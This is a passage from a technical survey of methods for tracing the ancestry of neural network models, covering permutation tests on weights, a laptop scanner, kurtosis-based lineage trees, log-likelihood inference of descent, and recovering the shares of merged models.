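The scores on public models are harder to interpret as a formal test. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its official chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. Thakur and Khoury write that seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, although their list gives OpenLLaMA 0.0004. Code Llama's score is still more than 800 times OpenLLaMA's. The formal rule calls a model related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison set. With n unrelated models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so seven models can't give a p-value below 0.125. The p-value depends only on how the scores rank, so it ignores the size of the gap, which is the persuasive evidence here.

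### Testing independence by shuffling

Zhu and colleagues avoid the shortage of unrelated models by making a background from the pair under test. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Whether two models share an origin depends on their initial weights. Models initialized with separate random numbers count as independent, even if they are trained on the same data or one is trained on the other's outputs.

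The basic test has three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between models A and B, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them so that A's output stays the same. Measure the similarity of this copy to B, and repeat the step T times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A was, and compute p = (1 + count) / (T + 1).

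(The actual procedure breaks ties at random.)

The p-value is valid because the hidden units have no preferred order at the start of training, and standard training methods treat them all alike. Training was therefore as likely to produce any of the shuffled copies as A itself, a property statisticians call exchangeability. If B is independent of A, A is equally likely to take any rank among the copies in similarity to B. If B descends from A, their units line up only in the original order, so A should be more similar to B than any copy is. Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.01.

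A faster version gives much smaller p-values without making any copies. It takes a matrix with one row per hidden unit from each model and finds the one-to-one matching of rows with the highest total cosine similarity. For relatives, row 1 should match row 1, row 2 should match row 2, and so on. For independent models, every matching is equally likely, so statistical theory gives the p-value directly from the rank correlation between the matching and the original order. Fisher's method then combines the p-values p₁ to p_L from L layers into

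X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom if the models are independent.

Zhu and colleagues ran both versions on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B. These form 210 pairs, 69 with a common ancestor and 141 without. For all 69 related pairs, the shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest it can give, and the matching test gave one below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for a valid test. With a cut-off of 0.01, such a test wrongly flags about one independent pair in a hundred. A far stricter cut-off for the matching test would still have caught every related pair.

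Shuffling also makes the distance between weights useful as a measure, though it had seemed unreliable. Xu and colleagues argued against using it in 2024 because related models are sometimes farther apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of distance and classified the pairs correctly, probably because the shuffled copies show how large the distance would be for each pair if the two models had no common ancestry.

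Similar training doesn't appear to cause false positives. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7B models with the architecture of the Allen Institute's OLMo on the same dataset, but with different random initial weights and the data in a different order. When they compared the models' weights after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the matching test gave p-values from 0.641 to 0.819. These runs are short by current standards, but the test's validity follows from the mathematics of shuffling and does not depend on the length of training.

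The test is valid as long as its assumptions hold for one of the two models. Meta, for example, could test a suspected copy of Llama without trusting the maker's account of its training. If the maker shuffled the copy's hidden units after fine-tuning, the test could miss the relationship, but it would not become more likely to flag an independent model as related.

### A scanner for public models

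The scanner in *modelDNA* combines several of these signals and can run on an ordinary laptop. For a 7B model, it reads 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB file and takes about two minutes. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive entries from each large matrix. It chooses the positions by a fixed rule based on the matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from two models of the same shape always correspond. It then uses the samples and a few small vectors to compute standard-deviation curves, cosines between sampled weights, cosines between normalization and bias vectors, and spectra.

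A logistic model turns these four kinds of evidence into a probability. If the scanner cannot compute one of them, it fills in the average value for unrelated pairs. It reports a relationship if the probability is at least 0.90, and labels the evidence suggestive but unresolved if the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious settings because they regard a false accusation as worse than a missed relationship.

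Bin Adil and Aamir tested the scanner on 15 models from Hugging Face whose publishers document their parentage, and compared each model with eight candidate parents. Thirteen of the models counted as positives, and the scanner ranked the right parent first for all thirteen. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.9426. The 107 negatives paired models with wrong parents from other families, or paired unrelated parents with each other, and the highest probability among them was 0.6596. The paper states that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but this highest-scoring negative did. The scanner made no false reports at the 0.90 threshold.

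Bin Adil and Aamir scored the other two models separately, as cases where the scanner should abstain. One was a copy in a 4-bit format that the scanner couldn't unpack. It abstained on the packed matrices but still ranked the true parent first using the remaining signals. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The scanner reported the mismatch in depth and returned "no match". Bin Adil and Aamir count this as an abstention, but a user who read only the verdict could mistake it for evidence that the models are unrelated.

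The test set is small, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. Even if the 107 trials were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3% despite the absence of errors, and the trials are not independent because the same eight parents recur. The chance of a false match also grows when the scanner compares one model with many candidates. If each comparison with the 37 base models in its database had an independent 1% chance of a false match, about 31% of unrelated models would match at least one. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to synthetic examples and trust the rankings more than the exact values. The scanner uses a separate tool to estimate the parents' shares in a merge.

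### Disguised models

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can re-parameterize the model, changing its weights but not its output, for example by reordering the hidden units or rescaling paired matrices in opposite directions. Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The plain cosine lost more than 93% of its signal in every case, while their centred score changed by less than one part in ten million. The centred score is computed from a product of two matrices, where reordering or rescaling the hidden units cancels out. GhostSpec and *SELF* use attention products to protect their spectra in a similar way.

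| Test | After re-parameterization | Models it can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between weights | Falls sharply | Same matrix shapes |
| Standard-deviation curves | Withstand reordering, but not uneven rescaling | Different depths |
| Spectra of attention products | Withstand reordering and paired rescaling | Different depths and widths |
| Centred residual signatures | Withstand reordering and paired rescaling | Same depth and width |
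| Shuffling and row-matching tests | May miss the relationship | Same architecture |
| Zhu and colleagues' robust test | Withstands reordering | Different architectures |

The standard deviation of a matrix does not depend on the order of its entries, so Bin Adil and Aamir seem too pessimistic when they list the standard-deviation curves among the signals that fail after reordering. Rescaling that differs from layer to layer is a more serious problem, because it can change the shape of the curve.

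Zhu and colleagues designed their robust test for disguised models. In most current transformers, each hidden unit has a row in both the gate matrix and the up matrix. Anyone who reorders the rows of one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test runs text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once using the outputs of the gate matrices and once using those of the up matrices. The two matchings agree if the models are related, even if someone has reordered the units. For unrelated models, they agree no more than two random shuffles would.

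The robust test has not been proven to give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were close to those of a valid test, and it detected all 69 related pairs. Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward parts in turn with a new one trained from random weights to imitate the original. The test still linked the new part to Llama 2.

No test can rule out every attempt to disguise a shared origin. Zhu and colleagues found transformations that evade HuRef's measure, which was designed to resist disguise, and they concede that nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a model's output. Thakur and Khoury tried to lower the score on their own test by further optimising a small 24-layer network. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it clearly below that level raised the error by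 12%. The increase in error may be quite different for a large language model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an accuser could also manipulate HuRef's disguise-resistant measure by choosing input tokens that make two unrelated models look similar. They also report a high rate of false positives for REEF, a method that compares the models' internal activations on the same text. Wang and colleagues' figures partly support this. REEF easily separated relatives of Llama 2 from unrelated models, but it gave Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.8301 with the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B and 0.8495 with one of Mistral's real descendants. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but a gap of 0.02 makes it hard to set a reliable threshold between related and unrelated models.

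### What a match leaves open

If two models match, their weights probably come from a common source, but the match does not show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in either direction, and Zhu and colleagues' tests do not distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. Determining the order requires further evidence, such as dates or a closer analysis of the weights.

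A match between two whole models also doesn't show how much one took from the other. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines some layers from Mistral 7B with layers of a different design. When Zhu and colleagues compared individual matrices in the first layer, they got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrices, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the gate and up matrices. The query matrices evidently came from Mistral, but the test found no sign that the gate and up matrices did.

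The weights contain no evidence of intent. A developer who unknowingly fine-tunes a mislabelled copy of Qwen will produce a model whose weights match Qwen's. Whether a match points to a breach of licence depends on the licence and on any private agreement between the developers. Many licences allow derivatives, and some require only attribution.

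## Reconstructing the order and direction of descent

Measures such as the distance or the cosine between two models' weights are symmetric, so they can show which models are closely related but not which was derived from which. If three models form a chain X – Y – Z, the original may be X or Z, or it may be Y, with X and Z both derived from it. An undirected tree of n models fits n different lineages, one for each model that could be the root. Identifying the root fixes the direction of every link, because descent always runs away from the root.

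The direction matters because licence terms and security flaws pass only from parent to child. One way to recover it is to find a property of a model that changes consistently during further training.

### MoTHer

Horwitz and colleagues look for such a property in the weights. Their method, MoTHer (from "Model Tree Heritage"), first sorts the models into families by clustering them on the distances between their weights. Without this step, it would place unrelated models in one tree. Architecture alone is not enough to separate the families, since the image models DINO, MAE and CLIP share an architecture but have unrelated weights.

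Within each family, the method then measures how far apart every two models are. For full fine-tuning, it takes the ordinary distance between corresponding layers and averages over the L layers:

D(u, v) = (1/L) (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + ‖u₂ − v₂‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖)

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. For LoRA, the method uses the highest rank, across layers, of the difference between two models' weights. Two siblings can differ by a matrix whose rank is the sum of their adapters' ranks, so each child is normally closer to the parent than to its sibling. The method ignores singular values below a small threshold, because rounding noise would otherwise raise the rank.

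The direction comes from kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread is due to rare extreme values. The score for a model is a sum over layers:

k = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w stands for the weights in a layer, μ for their mean and E for an average over the layer. A layer whose weights follow a bell curve contributes 3. A layer with 99% of its weights at ±1 and 1% at ±10 would contribute about 25.5.

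Horwitz and colleagues tracked this kurtosis score through training. It rose almost steadily during general training, such as pretraining on a broad dataset, and fell almost steadily during specialised training, such as fine-tuning for one task. They suggest that broad data push the weights towards more varied values and that narrow data need less variety. This explanation is only an intuition, so the evidence for using kurtosis comes from the measurements. Variance, skewness and entropy changed less consistently in the same runs.

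The kurtosis score has limits even for small models. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image model at nine different learning rates, kurtosis fell steadily in the runs that learned the task, but not at the two highest rates, where accuracy stayed below 20%. Kurtosis also became noisy once a model stopped improving, so the score may be unreliable for a model fine-tuned well past that point. Comparing the kurtosis of unrelated models gives no evidence of descent.

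The method combines distance and direction in one table of costs:

M = D + λ(K ⊕ T)

The entry M(i, j) is the edge weight for an arrow from model i to model j. K(i, j) is 1 if model i has the lower kurtosis and 0 otherwise. T(i, j) is 1 if the training was general and 0 if it was specialised. The user has to state in advance which it was. K ⊕ T, the "exclusive or" of the two, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With specialised training, the parent should have the higher kurtosis, so an arrow from lower to higher kurtosis gets the penalty λ. With general training, an arrow from higher to lower kurtosis gets the penalty instead.

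Horwitz and colleagues set λ to 0.3 times the average distance, and the results hardly changed when they used other multiples between 0 and 5. The last step is to find the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the lowest-weight set of arrows that gives every model except one exactly one parent and contains no loops.

### A four-model example

Suppose that R, A, B and C belong to one family and that all the training between them was specialised. Their kurtosis scores are 9 for R, 7 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, and the distances between them are:

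| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| A | | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| B | | | 2.1 |

The cheapest way to connect all four is through R–A, A–C and R–B, for a total of 3.2. Distance alone leaves any of the four as a possible root. If we count each model's distance to itself as zero, the 16 entries of the full distance table average 1.075, so λ is 0.3 × 1.075, or about 0.32. Adding the penalty separates the candidates:

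| Root | Arrows | Arrows from lower to higher kurtosis | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | R→A, R→B, A→C | 0 | 3.20 |
| A | A→R, R→B, A→C | 1 | 3.52 |
| B | B→R, R→A, A→C | 1 | 3.52 |
| C | C→A, A→R, R→B | 2 | 3.84 |

MoTHer uses the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which can find the best tree without listing every tree. It first selects the lowest-weight incoming arrow for each model: A→R (1.32) for R, R→A (1.0) for A, R→B (1.2) for B, and A→C (1.0) for C. R and A are now each other's parents. Removing the higher-weight arrow in this loop, A→R, leaves R as the root.

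The result in this example also depends heavily on the kurtosis of the root and its neighbours. If noise raised B's score from 6 to 10, the arrow from R to B would incur the penalty and the arrow from B to R would not, so the method would choose B as the root. A wrong training label does more damage. If the user had labelled the training as general, the tree with the lowest total would start from C, at 3.52, compared with about 4.2 for the correct tree.

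### MoTHer's test results

Most of the test models were small. Horwitz and colleagues built four groups of 105 vision transformers, which are image classifiers, with about 86 million weights each. Every group contained five trees, each with a public pretrained model at the root, four children and sixteen grandchildren. A link counted as correct only if the method connected the right two models and correctly identified which was the parent.

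| Group | Share of links correct |
| --- | --- |
| LoRA with varying ranks | 1.00 |
| LoRA with one fixed rank | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 |
| A mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.83 |

The score of 0.83 is probably too low. All five trees in the mixed group scored 0.9, and the paper's text gives 0.9 for the whole group. In the other three groups, the overall score is the average of the five trees' scores.

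Wrong kurtosis scores caused the errors in the fully fine-tuned group. The rank-based distance helped with adapters, since accuracy on the group with varying ranks fell to 0.78 without it. In a similar group, accuracy fell only from 0.89 to 0.883 after half the models had their weights rounded to 8 bits, and it was still 0.85 when every model had 90% of its weights set to zero.

Accuracy was lower on a deeper tree, at 0.79 for 121 models over five levels, compared with 0.85 for the three-level tree from the same root. Small errors can matter a great deal for tracing ancestry, because one wrong link near the root gives every model below it the wrong ancestors.

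The only test on models made by others used Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, five versions of an image generator whose documentation records their descent. MoTHer got three of the four links right but placed version 1.4 below its sibling, version 1.3. Horwitz and colleagues had labelled these versions as general training, which reverses the kurtosis rule, because each was meant to be a better general-purpose model. That label is reasonable, but someone investigating undocumented models might not know enough to choose it.

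The clustering step made no mistakes in the main tests, but Horwitz and colleagues gave it the correct number of families. An investigator studying a large repository would have to estimate that number.

### The Model Atlas

Several of MoTHer's assumptions fail in public repositories, where models can have more than one parent and many uploads are copies. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) propose a "Model Atlas" that allows for both. The atlas is a directed acyclic graph. Each node represents a model and records its known properties, and each arrow represents a change to the weights and records how the developer made it. They used Hugging Face's records to map part of this atlas, covering about 63,000 models.

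Because most of the real graph is missing, they also wrote an algorithm to fill in the links. It drops kurtosis and relies on regularities that they found in more than 400,000 documented relationships:

- Parents have earlier upload times than their children in 99.73% of documented pairs, so the algorithm uses time to set the direction.
- 99.41% of quantized models have no recorded children, so it treats all of them as childless.
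- If several models have identical weights, it keeps one as a possible parent and treats the rest as childless.
- Merging software usually names the parents on the model card, so it accepts those links as given.

Weight distance still determines which models are neighbours, but two common patterns need different treatment. A developer who tries several settings on one parent produces a "fan" of siblings, which may be closer to each other than to the parent. A developer who saves copies during one training run produces a "snake", in which each copy descends from the one before it.

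To tell a snake from a fan, the algorithm takes a model's five nearest neighbours by weight and checks whether the closest in weight are also the closest in upload time. If they are, it treats the pattern as a snake and links the model to its closest predecessor. Otherwise it treats the pattern as a fan and chooses the oldest neighbour as the parent. It compares only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, so calculating the distances takes much less computation. Once the distances are calculated, it can link thousands of models in seconds.

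Horwitz and colleagues tested these rules on three families from Hugging Face, using the recorded parents as the correct answers. They compared the rules with MoTHer and with a trivial method that makes every model a child of the most popular parent.

| Family | Most popular parent | MoTHer | Atlas rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.0% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0% | 19.3% | 80.4% |
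| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.8% | 50.5% | 85.1% |

MoTHer did much worse here than on the vision transformers, and on the Llama family it did worse than the trivial method. Its high scores on purpose-built trees don't carry over to real repositories. Quantized copies may have been the main problem, because they are so close to their originals that either could be mistaken for the parent of a third model. When Horwitz and colleagues removed the rule about quantized models from their own algorithm, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%. They write that every rule contributes, but removing the rule about duplicates raised accuracy on Stable Diffusion to 88.8%.

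The 99.73% figure for upload times probably overstates the rule's reliability. An uploader can usually name a parent only if that parent is already on the site. If a developer releases a parent after its child, the link may never enter the record, so the documented pairs would contain few exceptions. Upload time is even weaker evidence in a dispute, because someone who obtained an unreleased model and posted a copy first would look like its original developer.

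The rule about quantized models has a similar weakness, because the 99.41% is a share of models, not links. The algorithm would assign the wrong parent to every child of a heavily used quantized copy, such as some of Unsloth's. This may do little harm when tracing the original base model, since the next-best parent is often the unquantized original.

Even a partial atlas can supply missing information about models. Among 17,500 relatives of Mistral 7B, only 300 had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest documented relatives predicted its score with an average error of 3.1 points, while a simple baseline was off by 8.5. A majority vote among childless siblings matched a model's declared licence 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common licence. The licence predictions are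 useful for searching, but uploaders could have declared the wrong licence for a whole group of siblings.

The atlas also shows that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others named as a source had disappeared from Hugging Face. One of them, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, had left 3,038 broken references. Horwitz and colleagues put it back into the graph by hand, which restored the structure of the family. They note that an earlier method can also recover a lost model's weights from a small number of its LoRA fine-tunes.

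### Tracing descent through log-likelihoods

Some models are available only through an online service, so an investigator can't measure distances between their weights. If the service reports the probability a model assigns to a given text (grey-box access), *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* offers a way to recover the direction of descent.

The method, TRACE, relies on a side effect of fine-tuning. Training on a set of examples makes their answers more probable, and a child that starts from the trained weights keeps some of that increase. For a prompt x with the answer y, the fit of model m is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

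S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log p_m(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

For each task τ, the investigator averages the difference in fit between two models, f and m, over a set of examples. The result, δ_τ(f → m), is positive if m fits the task better than f does. Swapping f and m reverses the sign, and the investigator uses this asymmetry to infer the direction of descent.

If f is the parent of m, just one task should show a clear gain, namely the task of the last round of fine-tuning. If f is a more distant ancestor, several tasks should show gains. If f is a descendant of m, at least one task should show a loss, and if the two are on separate branches, there should be both gains and losses. TRACE-Edge, the main version of the method, turns this into a score:

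s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

Here δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest differences, and δ_min is the smallest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Base on mathematics to make Math, then fine-tunes Math on summaries to make Math-Sum. Assume each round improves the fit to its task by 0.5 and changes nothing else. The arrow from Math to Math-Sum scores 0.5. The arrow from Base to Math-Sum scores 0, because both tasks improved by 0.5, and the arrow from Math-Sum back to Math scores −0.5. TRACE-Edge computes this score for every ordered pair of models and finds the directed tree with the highest total.

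The score can fail if one task leaves a much stronger trace than the others. If the mathematics training had improved the fit by 2.0 instead of 0.5, the arrow from Base to Math-Sum would score 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the correct arrow from Math would still score 0.5. The paper does report much larger gains for mathematics than for other tasks. A second version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the root, then looks for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task. This avoids comparing the sizes of the gains directly.

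The tests used 25 purpose-built trees in five configurations, each with a Llama or Qwen model of 3 or 8 billion parameters at its root. Most trees had seven models, so a random guess would pick the correct parent with a probability of about 0.167. The table gives the average share of correct parents, first with examples from the actual training data and then with held-out examples, which come from the same datasets but were not used in training. The output-similarity baseline was given the correct root because its links have no direction.

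| Method | Training examples | Held-out examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every model a child of the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Tree from output similarity | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

With training examples, both versions of TRACE clearly beat the alternatives. With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge led by only 0.05, and its results varied widely. On the trees rooted at the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.233, which is worse than making every model a child of the root. On another tree, made by full fine-tuning, it scored perfectly with training examples but only 0.500 with held-out ones, compared with 0.867 for the output-similarity tree.

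A child model apparently inherits its parent's memory of particular examples more reliably than its parent's general improvement at the task. With training examples, the difference had the right sign for 22 of the 24 tasks (92%) that came from a model's earlier ancestors. With held-out examples, the share was only 46%. This is a problem for investigators, because a developer who hides a model's parent is unlikely to share the training data.

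TRACE also requires the investigator to know every task used to fine-tune any model in the tree and to have every intermediate model. It does not cover merges. The standard version needs the root to be known, although the paper proposes guessing it by choosing the model whose average fit varies least across tasks. This guess was right for 22 of the 25 trees when using training examples and 15 when using held-out examples. With held-out examples, it failed on all the deeper trees and on every tree whose tasks were all summarisation.

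For open-weight models, it is usually simpler to use the distances between weights. In the same 25 trees, a spanning tree built from these distances recovered every link, and the known root would determine the direction of each one. TRACE is therefore mainly useful when at least some of the weights are private.

### Testing a claimed parent

Many investigations begin with a specific claim, such as a company saying that someone fine-tuned its model. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test such a claim by checking whether the change in weights between the two models fits the change in their behaviour. They assume that a trusted authority has both models' weights.

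Let θ_P be the weights of the claimed parent, θ_C those of the child, and θ₀ those from which the parent's own training began. The authority builds a third model, called the evolution model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

This applies the fine-tuning step in reverse to the parent's starting point. The parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning removed or altered, and the evolution model is meant to capture the second part.

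For language models, Shang and colleagues gave all three models 300 prompts and collected five answers to each prompt. A small trained network condenses each model's answers into a vector, and another combines the vectors of the child and the evolution model. The lineage score is the cosine between that combination and the parent's vector. Both networks are trained on true parent–child pairs and on pairs without that relationship, so the method needs documented families before it can be applied to a new case.

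The score was lower for more distant ancestors. Among small image classifiers, it peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. One threshold can therefore establish descent, and a higher one can reject a false claim that a grandparent is the direct parent. MoTHer and TRACE could make that distinction only if their set of models included the actual parent.

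Among models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, detected about 80% in both families but wrongly accepted 33% and 21%. These results come from a few dozen models in each family. To measure how well the score separates parents from grandparents in language models, Shang and colleagues used siblings in place of grandparents, since both are two steps away. This substitution may have affected the result, because a sibling, unlike a grandparent, isn't on the model's own line of descent.

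Shang and colleagues also present a theorem that only a true descendant can satisfy the relation between the three models. The proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models can't behave like a fine-tuning step, which is close to what it is supposed to show. The measurements also suggest that much of the method's success comes from the trained networks. In one family of image classifiers, replacing the combining network with the simple addition suggested by the theory cut the detection rate from 99% to 43%. The evolution model also contributes, since leaving it out cut the rate to 66%.

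A forger could try to make a false parent by training it to imitate the child's answers. In the tests, such forgeries scored 0.31 or 0.32, far below the 0.7 required for a direct parent. But this protection depends on θ₀ being genuine, and Shang and colleagues assume that the platform hosting the models stores and certifies it. For the Llama tests, they used the public Llama-3.1-8B as θ₀ and its fine-tunes as the parents, because Meta has not released the weights from which Llama's pretraining began. A company that wants to prove that someone copied its base model would need to have kept its starting weights and a credible record of when it made them.

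## Identifying the parents of a merged model

MoTHer and TRACE assign each model at most one parent, and the Model Atlas identifies a merged model's parents from its model card. If the card is blank or wrong, the weights may still show which models were merged and in what proportions, though how clearly depends on the merging method.

### What merging does to the weights

Let B be a base model, W₁ to W_N its fine-tunes, and τᵢ = Wᵢ − B their task vectors. Linear averaging gives each fine-tune a share λ, and the shares sum to one:

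W_merge = λ₁W₁ + … + λ_N W_N

Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base:

W_merge = B + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_N τ_N

Here the λs can have any sum. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) replaces each τᵢ with Wᵢ − B and collects the terms, which gives the base a share of 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_N). The shares, including the base's, therefore always sum to one, though some may be negative. For example, if two fine-tunes each have λ = 0.7, the base's share is −0.4.

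Spherical interpolation (SLERP) with parameter t multiplies the weights of two models by sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω and sin(tΩ)/sin Ω, then adds them, where Ω is the angle between the models. If cos Ω = 0.99 and t = 0.5, both coefficients are 0.501, so the result is almost the plain average.

TIES treats each entry of the task vectors separately. Take τ₁ = (4, −1, 3, 2) and τ₂ = (2, 5, −4, 1).

1. Trim the smallest changes. Dropping one entry from each leaves (4, 0, 3, 2) and (2, 5, −4, 0).
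2. Choose a sign for each position, according to which sign has the larger total. The third position becomes negative because 4 is larger than 3.
3. Average only the non-zero entries that have the chosen sign. The result is (3, 5, −4, 2), while plain averaging would give (3, 2, −0.5, 1.5).

DARE drops entries at random, each with probability p, and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.4, an entry of 3 becomes 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 3. The popular combination DARE-TIES drops entries this way and then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does.

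The order of merging can also matter. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026) points out that TIES sets its trimming threshold from the models in the current merge, so merging A with B and then adding C can give a different result from merging B with C and then adding A. With linear averaging, combining A and B equally and then combining the result equally with C gives exactly the same model as a single merge with shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the weights can reveal the shares but not the number of steps.

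### Why merges mislead tree-building methods

In the earlier example, Mix is the average of Med and Code, two fine-tunes of Base. If the task vectors of Med and Code have length 1 and are at right angles, the two models are each 1 away from Base and 1.41 from each other, and Mix is 0.71 from all three. The shortest tree links Mix directly to each of the other three models and has a total length of 2.12. A tree with the two real fine-tuning links and a link from Med to Mix has a length of 2.71.

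MoTHer's kurtosis penalty is too small to correct this. Its usual setting gives λ = 0.21 here, so even if the arrows from Mix to Med and from Mix to Code both incur the penalty, the wrong tree has a total weight of only 2.54. Upload dates would rule that tree out, but a method that allows only one parent would still have to omit either Med or Code as a parent of Mix.

Biologists have the same problem when recombination joins two lines of descent and the histories form a network. *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026) suggests using separate trees for different blocks of variables. *Adapting cluster graphs for inference of continuous trait evolution on phylogenetic networks* (2025) describes models that treat a hybrid's trait as a weighted average of its parents' traits, much as each weight in a linear merge is a weighted average of the parents' weights.

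### Solving for the shares

Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of a given shape, a sample from a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their samples. If y is the sample from the suspected merge and x₀ to x_k are the samples from the candidates, then

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_k x_k

and the task is to find the shares α. TIES and DARE do not fit this equation entry by entry, but Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the deviations average out over about half a million samples for each kind of matrix. That is true of DARE's random dropping. It is less certain for TIES, which can make the whole update larger, as in the example above.

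Ordinary least squares would choose the shares that minimise the squared error. Bin Adil and Aamir report that this fails because the candidates are almost collinear, with cosines of 0.99 or more, so quite different shares fit almost equally well. They require the shares to sum to one, which lets them replace α₀ with 1 − α₁ − … − α_k:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + α_k(x_k − x₀)

If x₀ is the shared base, the differences on the right are sampled task vectors, which usually point in very different directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 176 language models in 16 families and found an average cosine of 0.023 between the updates of two models with the same base.

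Suppose that each model has three weights:

- Base = (10, 10, 1)
- P = (11, 10, 1), with task vector (1, 0, 0)
- Q = (10, 11, 1), with task vector (0, 1, 0)

Every pair of these models has a cosine similarity above 0.995, but the two task vectors are at right angles. A merge of 70% P and 30% Q has weights (10.7, 10.3, 1). Suppose an error of 0.1 in the last weight changes it to y = (10.7, 10.3, 1.1).

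Plain least squares fits y exactly, but with shares of 2.1 for Base, −0.3 for P and −0.7 for Q, which are far from the recipe. With the constraint, the target is y − Base = (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Its components along the two task vectors give shares of 0.7 for P and 0.3 for Q, which leaves 0 for Base. The error of 0.1 stays in the residual, the difference between y and the fit.

The constraint may matter less in real models. In this example, the base lies almost entirely in the plane of the two task vectors, so plain least squares can substitute the task vectors for the base and vice versa. If the task vectors were also at right angles to the base, both methods would give the fine-tunes the same shares, and plain least squares would fail only because of limited numerical precision.

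### The residual test

Any model can be fitted as a mixture of candidates, so the fit alone does not show that someone merged them. A high cosine between the model and its reconstruction does not show this either, because the shared base guarantees it. Bin Adil and Aamir instead measure how much the mixture reduces the residual left by the best single candidate. In the three-weight example, P alone leaves a squared error of 0.19 and the mixture leaves 0.01, a gain of about 95%.

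An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards has a gain of about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune that is a sibling of one candidate has a gain of about 0.25. To avoid reporting siblings as merges, the tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

Simple geometry also gives the sibling's figure of 0.25, which Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. If a fine-tune and two unrelated siblings have updates of length 1 at right angles to one another, the squared distance from the fine-tune to either sibling is 2. The midpoint of the siblings is closer to their common base, and its squared distance from the fine-tune is 1.5, a reduction of 25%. With three siblings as candidates, the reduction would be 33%, enough for a tool that measures residuals as squared distances to report a merge falsely. Adding the base to the candidates solves this, because the base is then the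 best single candidate and including the siblings doesn't reduce the distance further.

### Three published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the decomposition on three descendants of Mistral 7B with published recipes. One of them, NeuralPipe, is a SLERP merge of two fine-tunes. The recipe on Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B* page varies the interpolation weight t across the 32 layers, through 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for the attention matrices and through 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the feed-forward matrices. Fitting each layer separately recovered both curves, with correlations of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. The feed-forward curve was visibly off only in the first layer, where the parents were nearly identical and almost any mix of the two would fit.

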